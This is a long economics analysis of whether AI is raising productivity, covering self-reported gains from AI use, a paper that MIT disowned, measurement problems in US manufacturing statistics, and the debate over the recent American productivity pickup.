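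Records of actual work suggest that some programmers now produce far more code than before. Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex and found a small but growing share of days on which one contributor produced code that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours to write without AI. However, the study had no comparison group and used AI models to estimate the hours. The estimate also reflects the labor needed to write the code by hand, which can cost much more than anyone would have paid for the code.

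### Where the saved time goes

Even when AI does save time, output rises only if people use that time to produce something. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, and AI cuts the time needed for the usual work to 34 hours. If the engineer spends the other six hours on more of the same work, output rises by 18%. If two of those hours go to checking the AI's work, two to a project nobody needs and one to longer breaks, only one hour is left for the usual work, and output rises by 3%.

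People judging their own speed easily overlook the time they spend checking AI output, because a draft that appears in seconds feels finished. Low-value projects are harder to recognise, since AI does save a great deal of time on them. METR (2026) describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. Early in 2026, METR surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers, asking about speed and value separately. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

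Those figures may still be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

Whether longer breaks change measured productivity depends on the hours the employer records. If a salaried engineer finishes an hour early but the employer still records 40 hours, measured productivity doesn't change, although the engineer is better off. If the employer records 39 hours, measured productivity rises.

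A firm can also use saved time to cut staff, and its TFP gain then depends on the staff's share of its costs, as it does with energy savings. Suppose support agents account for 5% of a firm's costs and AI lets them resolve 15% more issues an hour. The firm needs 13% fewer agent hours to resolve the same number of issues, which saves 0.65% of its costs before it pays for the AI. If it keeps all the agents and no more customers call, it saves nothing. Forecasts for the whole economy add up these savings task by task, so they rest on the assumption that firms turn saved time into more output or lower costs.

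### The materials-laboratory paper that MIT disowned

MIT now says nobody should rely on *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that one of its doctoral students posted in November 2024. For about six months, it was some of the most striking evidence on AI and productivity. It described a randomised trial of an AI tool among 1,018 scientists at a large American company. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more product prototypes. The top tenth of scientists supposedly raised their output by 81%.

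*A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent* reports that The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic and Nature all covered the paper, and that researchers cited it dozens of times within months. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it in the press. They later took concerns about it to MIT, which investigated. MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The archive hosting the paper then removed it, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note on The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025).

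MIT has not published its findings. A materials scientist believes the data were invented, but this is a personal conclusion, given in the blog post *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*

The simplest check would have been to confirm that the trial took place. The paper didn't name the company, but a journal or supervisor could have asked in confidence for a contact there, the data agreement and the ethics approval. They had good reason to ask, because very few companies employ so many scientists on everything from metal alloys to biological materials, and the trial supposedly began years before the student started the doctorate. A company that had run such a large experiment would also be unlikely to hand the results to one student and take no credit.

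A materials scientist could have found other problems by reading the paper. It scored the novelty of all the new materials on a single scale based on atomic structure, although a new alloy and a new polymer are new in quite different ways. It also judged quality by properties such as refractive index, while a company usually cares more about whether a material is durable, cheap and easy to make.

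The results were also suspiciously tidy. Almost every measure showed a clear and statistically significant effect. A genuine study with a 90% chance of detecting each of ten real effects would detect all ten only about 35% of the time, if the tests were independent. The best scientists gained the most, which was also unusual, because less skilled workers had gained the most in the customer-support study. Neither oddity proves anything by itself, but readers could see both in the paper from the day it appeared.

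Peer review might not have caught any of this. According to the student's website, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* had invited a revised version of the paper, so the referees had apparently not rejected it. Referees usually judge the analysis and assume that the data exist.

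## Why official figures for manufacturing are hard to read

Official statistics show little sign that American factories are becoming more productive. Output per hour worked in manufacturing grew only 0.3% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, and TFP fell 0.3% in 2024. Part of this weakness is measurement error, because price indexes miss many improvements in manufactured goods. Correcting for that would put growth at roughly 1% a year, which is still slow.

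The figures are nearly useless as evidence about AI. If 23% of plants each gained 2% from AI, the sector would gain less than 0.5%. A routine revision in November 2026 changed recent growth in manufacturing output by three times that amount.

### The official figures

Manufacturing output per hour has grown 0.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is slightly above the 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019 and far below the average of 2.0% since 1987. Since late 2019, output has grown only 0.1% a year and hours have fallen only 0.2%. In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturing productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.5%, which left it 0.1% lower than a year earlier.

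For TFP, BLS's *Table 1. Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025) gives these changes:

| Change in 2024 | TFP | Output | All inputs | Capital | Labour | Energy, materials and services |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All manufacturing | −0.3% | −1.9% | −1.6% | +1.9% | −0.6% | −4.6% |
| Durable goods | −1.2% | −2.3% | −1.1% | +1.7% | −1.2% | −2.4% |
| Nondurable goods | +0.6% | −1.4% | −2.1% | +2.1% | +0.6% | −5.1% |

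Factories made less and cut their purchases sharply, but they had more machines and buildings than the year before. TFP fell because combined inputs shrank a little less than output.

BLS released industry figures for 2025 on 20 November 2026. TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to BLS's *Productivity News Releases*. In 2024 it rose in 12 of 19, counting manufacturing as one industry. Within manufacturing, labour productivity fell in 14 of 20 broad industries in 2025 and output fell in 17, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). These counts are only a rough guide because they weight small and large industries equally.

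Figures for narrower industries swing too much to reflect technology alone. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Detailed Industries* (2026) reports that TFP fell in 70 of 86 manufacturing industries in 2023, and that it fell 18.7% among makers of springs and wire. Most of that 18.7% drop must have come from weak demand, a different mix of plants and products, or errors in the data, because no industry loses that much technical knowledge in a year. From 1987 to 2023, however, TFP grew in 56 of the 86 industries.

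### Better products that look like higher prices

For most factories, measured output is sales adjusted for price changes:

**Growth in measured output = growth in sales − growth in the price index**

Suppose a pump maker installs AI inspection that catches hairline cracks human inspectors missed. The pumps last longer, and customers consider them 2% better. The price of a pump and the company's sales revenue both rise 3% that year. If the price index treats the whole 3% as inflation, measured output growth is 3 − 3 = 0%. But customers are paying 3% more for a pump that is 2% better, so the true price increase is about 1%, and true output grows by about 3 − 1 = 2%. If the factory uses the same inputs as before, its TFP also rises by about 2%, but measured TFP does not change.

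If the AI had reduced scrap instead, the factory would have bought less metal for the same sales, and its measured TFP would have risen. Official figures therefore capture gains from AI more reliably when it saves inputs than when it improves products. This matters because American listed companies seem to have gained from AI mainly through new products.

A missed improvement can also appear as a gain in another industry. A water company that buys the longer-lasting pumps needs fewer of them, so its recorded purchases fall while it supplies as much water as before. The pump maker's improvement then looks like higher TFP at the water company. Anyone estimating the error in manufacturing therefore has to trace goods from one industry to the next. If official chip prices don't reflect an improvement in chips, the measured output of chip makers is too low, but so are the measured inputs of the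 computer makers who buy the chips.

Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, do this with input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. To find the missed quality improvements, they compare the consumer price index with the producer and import price indexes that statisticians use for factories. The consumer price index adjusts more thoroughly for quality, according to *Is US Undercounting Manufacturing Productivity Growth*, a Chicago Booth article on the research. It also shows less inflation in industries where products change quickly.

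Suppose, for example, that the consumer index for televisions falls 10% a year and the producer index falls 6%. After ten years, shop prices have fallen 35% relative to factory prices. Retailers could hardly have cut their own costs and profits enough to explain that, so the producer index probably doesn't fully account for improvements in the televisions.

Atalay and colleagues first estimated that official figures understate annual TFP growth by 1.7 percentage points in durable manufacturing and 0.4 points in nondurable manufacturing. The revised paper, *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2026), lowers these estimates to 1.4 and 0.3 points, and finds that official figures slightly overstate TFP growth outside manufacturing. If durable and nondurable manufacturing have equal weight, the average understatement for manufacturing is about 0.85 points a year.

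Between 2009 and 2023, manufacturing TFP fell slightly while TFP in the private economy rose 0.8% a year, according to a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, also titled *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2025). Adding the 0.85 points to manufacturing's annual TFP growth would bring it close to that of the rest of the economy.

The estimate could be too high. Retailing became cheaper as large chains and online shops expanded, which lowers consumer prices without a change in the product. The consumer index may also adjust too much for quality in some cases. And consumers don't buy machine tools or industrial chemicals, so the size of the error is extrapolated for much of manufacturing.

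Missed quality improvements also explain the low level of growth better than they explain the slowdown. If the error was 0.85 percentage points in every period, correcting it would raise labour productivity growth since 2019 from 0.3% to about 1.15% a year, and the average since 1987 from 2.0% to about 2.85%. The gap between the two would still be 1.7 points. Missed quality could explain the slowdown only if the price indexes had become much less accurate over time.

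### The weight of computers and chips

Atalay and colleagues also found that nearly all measured TFP growth in manufacturing since 1987, and its decline after the 2000s, came from a few computer-related industries. A small industry can dominate the total if it grows fast enough:

**Contribution to manufacturing growth = the industry's weight × its own growth**

An industry with a 3% weight in manufacturing and productivity growth of 13% a year adds 0.39 percentage points to manufacturing's annual productivity growth. If the industry's productivity then stops growing, growth for manufacturing as a whole falls by 0.39 points, even though productivity in the other 97% grows as fast as before.

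Labour productivity in computer and peripheral equipment manufacturing rose 13.0% a year on average from 1987 to 2025, according to BLS's figures by industry. At that rate, output per hour grows about a hundredfold in 38 years. Most of the increase comes from price indexes that count a faster computer as more output, rather than from workers assembling more computers per hour. The industry's labour productivity fell 0.4% a year from 2007 to 2019 and has risen 5.5% a year since.

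It is hard to know how much of that collapse was real. American firms moved much of their computer production abroad, and improvement in what remained may have slowed. Price indexes may also have become worse at measuring that improvement. The Federal Reserve, which publishes its own index of factory output, constructs its own price indexes for semiconductors and computer storage instead of using those from BLS.

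TFP figures that exclude computers and electronics are more useful for understanding ordinary factories. *Product Quality Improvement and US Manufacturing Productivity*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, includes a chart of these figures. Reported TFP stays between about 100 and 107 throughout, while the version corrected for quality reaches about 118. Measured TFP in factories that make food, furniture or engines was therefore growing little even before the slowdown in total manufacturing TFP, so that slowdown is poor evidence that something has recently gone wrong in them.

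The same arithmetic could soon mislead in the other direction. If demand from AI data centres raises output per hour at American computer and chip makers, manufacturing productivity will rise even if other factories have gained nothing from using AI.

### Parts, production and staff from other firms

Switching to cheaper imported parts can raise a factory's measured TFP even if its efficiency hasn't changed. Suppose a factory with annual costs of $10 million spends $1 million on motors from an American supplier, then switches to a foreign supplier that sells the same motors for $700,000. Statisticians normally track the price of each supplier's product over time, so if neither supplier has changed its price, the price indexes don't include the 30% drop. Spending on motors has fallen 30% while their price appears unchanged, so the factory seems to use 30% fewer motors. Motors were 10% of its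 costs, so measured TFP rises by 3%, although the factory makes the same goods from the same parts.

This problem has grown in markets for parts and materials as buyers have shifted towards cheaper suppliers in developing countries such as China (Byrne, Kovak and Michaels, 2017). The error for the whole sector depends on how fast they shift. If materials are 45% of costs, and each year factories move 1% of their purchases to suppliers who charge 30% less, measured TFP growth is too high by 0.45 × 1% × 30%, or about 0.14 percentage points a year. If the cheaper parts are also worse, some of the price gap reflects quality and the error is smaller.

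This error overstates past growth, so it partly offsets the understatement from missed quality improvements. It can also understate growth. If tariffs send factories back to more expensive domestic suppliers, the factories' spending on parts rises with no recorded price increase. They then appear to use more parts for each product, so measured TFP falls even though they are no less efficient.

Some firms design goods and pay others to make them. Byrne and colleagues call them "factoryless manufacturers" and note that their number is growing. American statistics classify a site by its main activity, so a site where people only design and sell products often counts as wholesale trade or business services.

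Suppose 100 engineers and 100 assembly workers share a site. The engineers' work adds $20 million of value a year and the assembly workers' $10 million, so value added per worker is $150,000. The firm then hands assembly to a contractor, who takes on the 100 assembly workers. Official statistics no longer count the engineers' site as manufacturing, and value added per worker among the assembly workers, who still count, is $100,000. Measured labour productivity in this part of manufacturing has fallen by a third, though everyone does the same work as before. If the assembly workers had added more value per worker than the engineers, measured productivity would have risen.

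The effect on manufacturing growth depends on how much work moves each year. In the example, if 1% of manufacturing workers were engineers at such sites, each adding twice as much value as an assembly worker, their departure would cause a one-time drop of about 1% in average value added per worker. The classification matters more directly for AI, because design offices have many uses for generative AI and any gain from it at a firm without factories is counted outside manufacturing. Wholesale trade had the largest TFP gain of any major industry in 2025, although wholesalers have many other ways to become more efficient.

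Agency workers distort labour productivity in the same way as other outsourcing. If a plant replaces 10 of its 100 employees with agency staff, their hours count towards the agency's industry and the plant's measured output per hour rises 11%. TFP is distorted less because BLS counts the agency's fee as an input, under purchased services. BLS notes that contracted labour can raise the contribution of intermediate inputs, which was the leading source of labour productivity growth among detailed manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2023. That contribution also includes extra materials and other services, so it is only an upper limit on what agency workers could explain.

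The direction of the error depends on the state of the economy. In a boom, plants add agency staff and their productivity looks too high. In a slump, they usually let agency staff go first. If a plant with 95 employees and 5 agency workers sends the 5 home when orders fall 5%, its output drops 5% but its recorded hours, which exclude agency workers, stay the same. Measured labour productivity falls 5%, even though the remaining employees work as efficiently as before. This may account for some of the weakness in measured productivity after 2021, when factory output was falling.

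### Idle machines

BLS counts idle machines as if they were running, so measured TFP falls when factories lose orders. In the detailed industry figures, the number of industries with rising TFP peaked in 1992, 2003, 2010 and 2021, all years of recovery after a recession, and was low in the recession years of 1991, 2001 and 2009. These swings are unlikely to reflect changes in the pace of invention.

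The size of the error is approximately:

**Error in TFP growth = capital's weight × change in the share of capacity in use**

The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2025) estimated that manufacturers were using 78.4% of their capacity in late 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026) put the share at 76.8% in late 2022. The input figures for 2024 imply a weight for capital of roughly 0.3, so this 2% fall in utilization would lower measured TFP by about 0.6%. It helps to explain why TFP fell in 65 detailed industries in 2022.

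Changes in capacity use explain very little of later TFP growth. In late 2025, factories were using 76.4% of capacity, only slightly less than three years before, so idle machines lowered TFP growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. In October 2026 the share was 77.1%, compared with a long-run average of 78.2%. A full return to that average would raise TFP by about 0.4%, even if AI had no effect.

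This correction relies on data that are also revised. In 2025, the Federal Reserve put manufacturers' capacity use in late 2024 at 74.8%. An economist who used that figure would have calculated that idle machines had lowered TFP by 1.4% since late 2021. The Federal Reserve has since raised its estimates for 2022 to 2025 by an average of about three-quarters of a percentage point.

### Revisions as large as the growth itself

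Statisticians first estimate recent output from partial information, then correct the estimate when fuller data arrive from the Census Bureau. The Federal Reserve published such a correction on 24 November 2026. Chinn (2026), in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*, calculates that the correction lowered estimated growth in manufacturing output since January 2025 from 4% to 2.6%.

The Federal Reserve's revision mostly moved growth from 2025 to 2023 and 2024. Output in October 2026 was 3¼% above its December 2022 level, close to the earlier estimate. The revision therefore has little effect on estimates of long-run growth, but it is a serious problem for judging whether productivity picked up when factories began using newer AI, because that depends on when the growth took place.

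In November 2025 the Federal Reserve revised its estimate of the change in manufacturing output between February 2020 and August 2025 from a 1.5% rise to a 1.5% fall. That 3-point correction is larger than all the labour productivity growth that BLS now reports since late 2019, which is 0.3% a year, or about 2% in total.

Revisions to output directly change measured productivity. BLS first reported that manufacturing productivity rose at an annual rate of 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026, then revised this to a fall of 0.5% after the new data arrived. It also lowered its estimate of second-quarter growth from 2.9% to 2.0%.

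For some industries, the Federal Reserve estimates monthly output from the hours that production workers put in, with a correction factor to bring the result into line with later Census data. Suppose AI lets a plant make 5% more with the same hours. Until the Census data arrive, an estimate based on hours will show no increase in output, and so no increase in productivity. If the plant instead makes the same output with 5% fewer hours, the estimate will show output falling 5% and productivity unchanged. In both cases the early productivity figure reflects the statistician's assumption about output per hour, and AI's effect can appear only when the figures are revised.

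BLS did not publish detailed TFP for 2023 until June 2026, a year later than usual, partly because the Census Bureau had replaced its annual survey of manufacturers with a new one. The Federal Reserve notes that the Census Bureau withheld more manufacturing figures from the new survey's first results than it typically had from the old survey's, and did not include product shipments in the published results for 2023 and 2024. The Federal Reserve filled gaps with estimates. The new data reach only 2024, so the figures for 2025 and 2026, when AI use was highest, are still the least certain.

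### Whether an effect of AI would be visible

Suppose that 23% of plants use AI, the share in the American plant survey, that they are of average size, and that each becomes 2% more productive. The gain for the whole sector is:

**0.23 × 2% = 0.46%**

Spread over five years, that gain is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The November 2026 revision changed output growth since January 2025 by 1.4 points, three times the full five-year gain. Each of these plants would have to gain about 6% from AI to change the manufacturing total as much as the revision did.

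More generous assumptions raise the estimated gain, but it stays below the 2025 revision of 3 points. Larger plants use more AI, so AI users may account for more than 23% of output. If they account for 40% and each gains 2%, the sector gains 0.8%. AI use has also spread since 2021. If every plant used AI and gained 2%, the sector would gain 2%, which is more than the 2026 revision. If some of the gain consisted of better products, the price indexes would not fully capture it either.

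Losses would be just as hard to see. McElheran and colleagues' results support an early loss of perhaps 1% to 3% of value added for the average AI user, which would lower the whole sector's value added by between 0.2% and 0.7% if the same 23% of plants were affected. The official figures are compatible with either a gain or a loss of this size, since they show a fall in TFP but may miss improvements in quality.

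Comparing industries that use a lot of AI with industries that use little would remove errors that affect all of manufacturing equally, but it would leave the noise in each industry's figures. Suppose that a third of plants use AI in half of the 86 detailed industries, and 13% do in the other half. If AI raises TFP by 2% at each plant that uses it, TFP should rise by 0.4 percentage points more in the first half than in the second. Suppose also that annual TFP growth varies between industries with a standard deviation of 6 points, which is plausible given the range from −18.7% to +13.4% in 2023. The margin of error for the difference between the two halves would then be about ±2.5 points.

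More years of data reduce the noise, but industries also differ in their long-run growth. From 1987 to 2023, TFP growth averaged between −2% and +2% a year in most of the 86 industries. A one-off gain of 0.4 points, spread over ten years, would raise annual growth by 0.04 points.

These limits make it hard to judge whether a policy has worked. *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, accepts the official slowdown as real and proposes that Congress create a 25% tax credit for firms that adopt AI, robots and similar technology. If the credit raised the share of plants with AI from 23% to 33%, and each new user's productivity rose 2%, manufacturing productivity would rise 0.2%. Congress could not tell from the official figures whether the credit had caused such a gain. It would need to link tax claims to the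 records of individual plants, and compare plants that claimed the credit with similar plants that could not.

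## How much of the American productivity pickup is due to AI

Productivity has grown much faster in American business as a whole than in manufacturing. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI probably explains very little of this pickup before 2025. Since then it may have added a few tenths of a percentage point a year, but nobody has shown this directly.

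The official TFP figures make it harder to attribute the productivity pickup to AI. TFP growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, while AI use was spreading quickly.

### The accounts for 2025

For private business as a whole, BLS's split of labour productivity growth has only three parts:

**Labour productivity growth = TFP growth + capital share × growth in capital per hour + labour share × growth in labour composition**

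In 2025, capital input grew 2.7% and hours grew 0.4%, so capital per hour grew 2.3%. The figures imply that capital's share of costs was about 0.39, so capital deepening contributed 0.39 × 2.3 = 0.9 percentage points to labour productivity growth. Labour composition, an adjustment for workers' age, education and sex, improved 0.6% and contributed 0.61 × 0.6 = 0.4 points. TFP contributed 0.8 points. These add up to 2.1 rather than the published 2.2 because of rounding.

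| Growth, % a year | 2007–19 | 2019–25 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour productivity | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Part from TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Part from capital deepening and labour composition | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Labour productivity growth rose by 0.7 percentage points between the first two periods. TFP accounts for 0.4 points of that rise, so it can't be due only to more machines and software per worker.

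Capital deepening shows little sign of an AI boom either, at least through 2024. Information-processing equipment, which includes servers, added only 0.3 percentage points to capital growth that year, and its contribution had fallen for two years in a row. Capital per hour grew faster than in the 2010s partly because hours grew more slowly.

The capital figure for 2025 is less reliable. BLS normally combines 90 types of asset, but for the latest year it has only six, one of which covers all business equipment. This matters if firms are buying a lot of servers, because BLS's usual method gives a dollar's worth of servers more weight than a dollar's worth of longer-lived machines. It does so because servers wear out or become obsolete quickly and have to earn back their cost in a few years.

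Suppose servers make up 10% of the equipment stock and grow 30%, while other equipment grows 2%. If all equipment is treated as a single category, it grows 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8%. If a dollar of servers has to earn twice as much a year as a dollar of other equipment, servers' weight rises to 18% and equipment grows 7.1%. If equipment accounts for a quarter of capital costs, the difference lowers TFP growth by about 0.2 points. The 0.8% for 2025 could therefore fall to 0.6% once BLS has the full detail, even if nothing else changes.

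### Three quarters of 2026

Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026, by BLS's first estimate, then 2.1% in the second and 4.9% in the third. The third-quarter rate is the highest since 2020, but it amounts to a rise in output per hour of only about 1.2% over those three months. Output per hour was up 2.4% from a year earlier, almost the same as the average since 2019.

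BLS first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that BLS raised this estimate after economic growth was revised from 3.4% to 4.3%. The revision to that quarter's productivity growth was larger than any plausible yearly effect of AI so far.

The size of the pickup also depends on the period used for comparison. Productivity growth since 2019 is 0.8 percentage points faster than in the previous business cycle, but only 0.1 points faster than the average since 1947. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) calculated in August that output per hour had risen about 2% in a year, only slightly more than the trend from 2004 to 2019. On this view, growth may only have returned to normal after an unusually slow decade.

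Statistical models don't settle whether faster growth will last. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model in which the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow growth. With data through 2025, the model puts the probability of a fast period at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, Musalem (2026) cites an estimate of 25% from his staff at the St. Louis Fed.

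Three years of data can't decide the question. Suppose trend growth is equally likely to be 1.5% or 3%, and quarterly growth rates vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If growth then averages 2.4% for 12 quarters, the probability of the faster trend rises only from 50% to 57%.

### The case that AI's gains are arriving

Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the Census Bureau factory study, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity was now visible. Fortune (2026) reported that he believes the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when firms start to benefit from earlier investment. He pointed to new official jobs figures. Output had grown steadily while firms had added few workers, so each worker must have been producing more.

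Others read the data the same way. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted in Fortune, concluded that AI was making a large contribution because output in information and communication technology had risen while employment there fell. Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national figures, but he changed his view in March 2026 after a large upward revision to those figures.

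But BLS's annual figures, published a month after Brynjolfsson's article, showed that labour productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. Growth was still faster than in the 2010s, but a take-off in 2025 should have made it faster than the year before.

The jobs figures may also have missed people who were still working. *Q1 2026* (Fleming, 2026) explains that many employers give BLS an accurate headcount in its monthly survey, including unauthorised immigrants, but BLS later adjusts the survey to match unemployment-insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers and so leave out many of these workers. BLS makes this adjustment in the jobs report it publishes each February, the report Brynjolfsson relied on.

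The error affects productivity growth only if the share of workers missing from the data changes. Suppose the corrected figures miss 1% of hours in one year and 1.5% in the next, while actual hours and output stay the same. Recorded hours fall by 0.5%, so output per hour appears to rise by 0.5%. Fleming thinks the problem may have grown in 2024 and 2025, but gives no estimate of its size.

Immigration policy can also change average productivity even when BLS counts everyone correctly. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that tighter rules remove workers from low-productivity jobs, which raises the average. If 90 workers each produce $100 an hour and ten each produce $50, the average is $95. If two of the ten leave, the average rises by about 1%, to $95.92, though no remaining worker produces more. In the TFP accounts,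 part of this gain should appear under labour composition, since the workers who leave often have less education than those who stay.

### A pickup that began before ChatGPT

In an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a policy institute, Syverson doubts that AI alone started the pickup. Leaving aside a temporary rise and fall during the pandemic, he dates the faster growth from mid-2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. Investment in AI was then still small compared with the economy. The increase in job changes and new businesses that began during the pandemic fits the timing better. He thinks AI could be contributing now, and that it becomes a more plausible cause the longer fast growth lasts.

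In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find that AI's effects on national productivity appear small so far and that the recent pickup probably comes from earlier causes. They note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, but still expect large and lasting effects later. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write that such technologies usually get better and cheaper first, then firms invest in them, and measurable gains for the whole economy come last.

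One earlier cause could be that firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by the economist Philip Luck, argues that firms have since let staff numbers fall. If a firm needs 95 workers but employs 100, and five leave without being replaced, output per worker rises 5.3% with no new technology. Luck finds that hours growth later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. Six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted neither the slowdown in hours nor faster productivity growth.

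This is good evidence about the years up to 2024, when Luck's industry productivity data end, but weaker evidence about 2025 and 2026, when firms used more and better AI. Because firms can let go of their surplus staff from 2021 only once, those cuts also become a less convincing explanation each year.

The timing argument doesn't rule out a recent effect of AI. Executives' answers to Baslandze and colleagues imply an average gain of 0.6% in 2025. If that average applied to the whole economy, it would account for most of the difference between growth of 2.2% that year and 1.5% in the previous cycle. But the executives probably overestimated the effect. A contribution of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points seems more likely, and AI must have contributed less in 2023 and 2024, when growth was already fast.

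### What industries can show

If AI caused the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use AI most. Productivity growth in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, looks like strong evidence for this. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy.

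Output per worker in this sector has long grown fast, though, averaging 7.7% a year since 2010, so only the 6 points above that average are new. The sector has only 1.8% of American jobs, but the St. Louis Fed's data imply that each worker produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7% of output. The extra growth would then add about 0.07 × 6 = 0.4 points to national labour productivity growth.

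That is large enough to matter, but it isn't necessarily a gain from using AI. Some of these companies sell AI or the computing it needs. If a data-centre company doubles its servers and its sales while keeping the same staff, output per worker doubles, but its TFP may not rise. To measure AI's effect on the sector's efficiency, we would need the sector's TFP, and we would have to separate companies that sell AI from those that only use it. A sector this small and changeable can also have an exceptional year for reasons unrelated to AI.

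A February 2026 Kansas City Fed bulletin compares AI use and labour productivity growth across all industries. In industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew about 2 percentage points a year faster between late 2023 and mid-2025. AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries. But explaining the pickup requires explaining how much each industry's contribution to national growth has changed since the 2010s, and AI use accounted for only 3% of the variation in that change.

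The two results differ because the fastest-growing industries tend to use the most AI, and many of them were already growing fast before AI. Suppose productivity grows 6% a year in software and 1% in restaurants, both before and after AI. If 30% of software firms and 5% of restaurants use AI, each 10 percentage points of AI use goes with 2 percentage points of extra growth, as in the Kansas City figures, even though AI has had no effect.

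Ernie Tedeschi, chief economist at the payments company Stripe, found that industries that use a lot of AI have faster productivity growth, but that they already did before the pandemic, according to Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026).

Syverson avoids this problem by comparing each sector's contribution to national growth in 2019–25 with its contribution in 2007–19. Sectors that used more AI tended to have larger increases, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, since its productivity accelerated sharply with little AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong. Syverson admits that leaving retail out is risky, and with so few sectors the result can easily depend on one of them.

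Comparing industries cannot establish whether AI caused the acceleration. Industries that use more AI may have accelerated because they also invested in cloud computing or had more surplus staff to shed. And if AI raised productivity by 1% in every industry, national productivity would rise by 1%, but the comparison would show no effect. Highfill and Samuels also use industry data. They find in their baseline model that AI raises productivity and saves inputs, but qualify this result with an alternative model.

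The most informative test would use industry TFP data for 2025 and 2026 to check whether TFP growth rose more in industries that adopted AI early than in other industries with similar earlier growth and similar surplus staff.

### Data centres as output and as capital

Spending on AI can raise output before anyone uses the AI. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, spending $6 billion on imported chips and $4 billion on American construction and equipment. National accounts add $10 billion of investment and subtract $6 billion of imports, so output rises by $4 billion that year. But the work also uses labour and capital, so if the builders are about as productive as other workers and use a similar amount of capital, neither labour productivity nor TFP changes.

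Once the centre opens, it needs few staff. Suppose it earns $2.5 billion a year after paying for electricity and other purchases, just enough to cover wear and a normal return to its owners. Annual output rises by $2.5 billion, and labour productivity rises with it, but TFP does not change because growth accounting attributes all the extra output to the new capital.

Ten such centres, costing $100 billion in total, would add $25 billion a year. American businesses produce very roughly $23 trillion a year, so this would raise labour productivity by about 0.1%. If companies kept adding $100 billion of data centres a year, beyond what they need to replace old ones, labour productivity growth would be about 0.1 percentage points faster for as long as the building continued.

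The San Francisco Fed thinks something like this explains why labour productivity has recently grown faster than the bank's own measure of TFP. In its view, workers have better tools, but firms have not yet found much better ways of using them. It notes that a similar gap opened in the mid-1990s, before the full benefits of computers and the internet appeared. Luck objects that output grew about 5% a year in the late 1990s, well above its usual 3%, whereas recent productivity growth has come mainly from slower growth in hours. His objection seems right for the years he studied. In the latest quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours were unchanged, which fits his objection less well, but one quarter is too little to establish a new pattern.

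Data centres can also lower TFP for a while, because servers waiting in a finished building for a power connection count as capital but produce no output.

Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. Official figures may therefore underestimate software output, as they can with improved factory goods.

### Busier people and machines

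Firms can also produce more by using what they already have more intensively. Tedeschi thinks this explains much of the recent growth, and gives the examples of longer production runs in existing factories, busier servers and fuller hotels. To estimate the improvement in technology itself, the San Francisco Fed subtracts this effect from TFP growth:

**Utilisation-adjusted TFP growth = TFP growth − growth from more intensive use of workers and capital**

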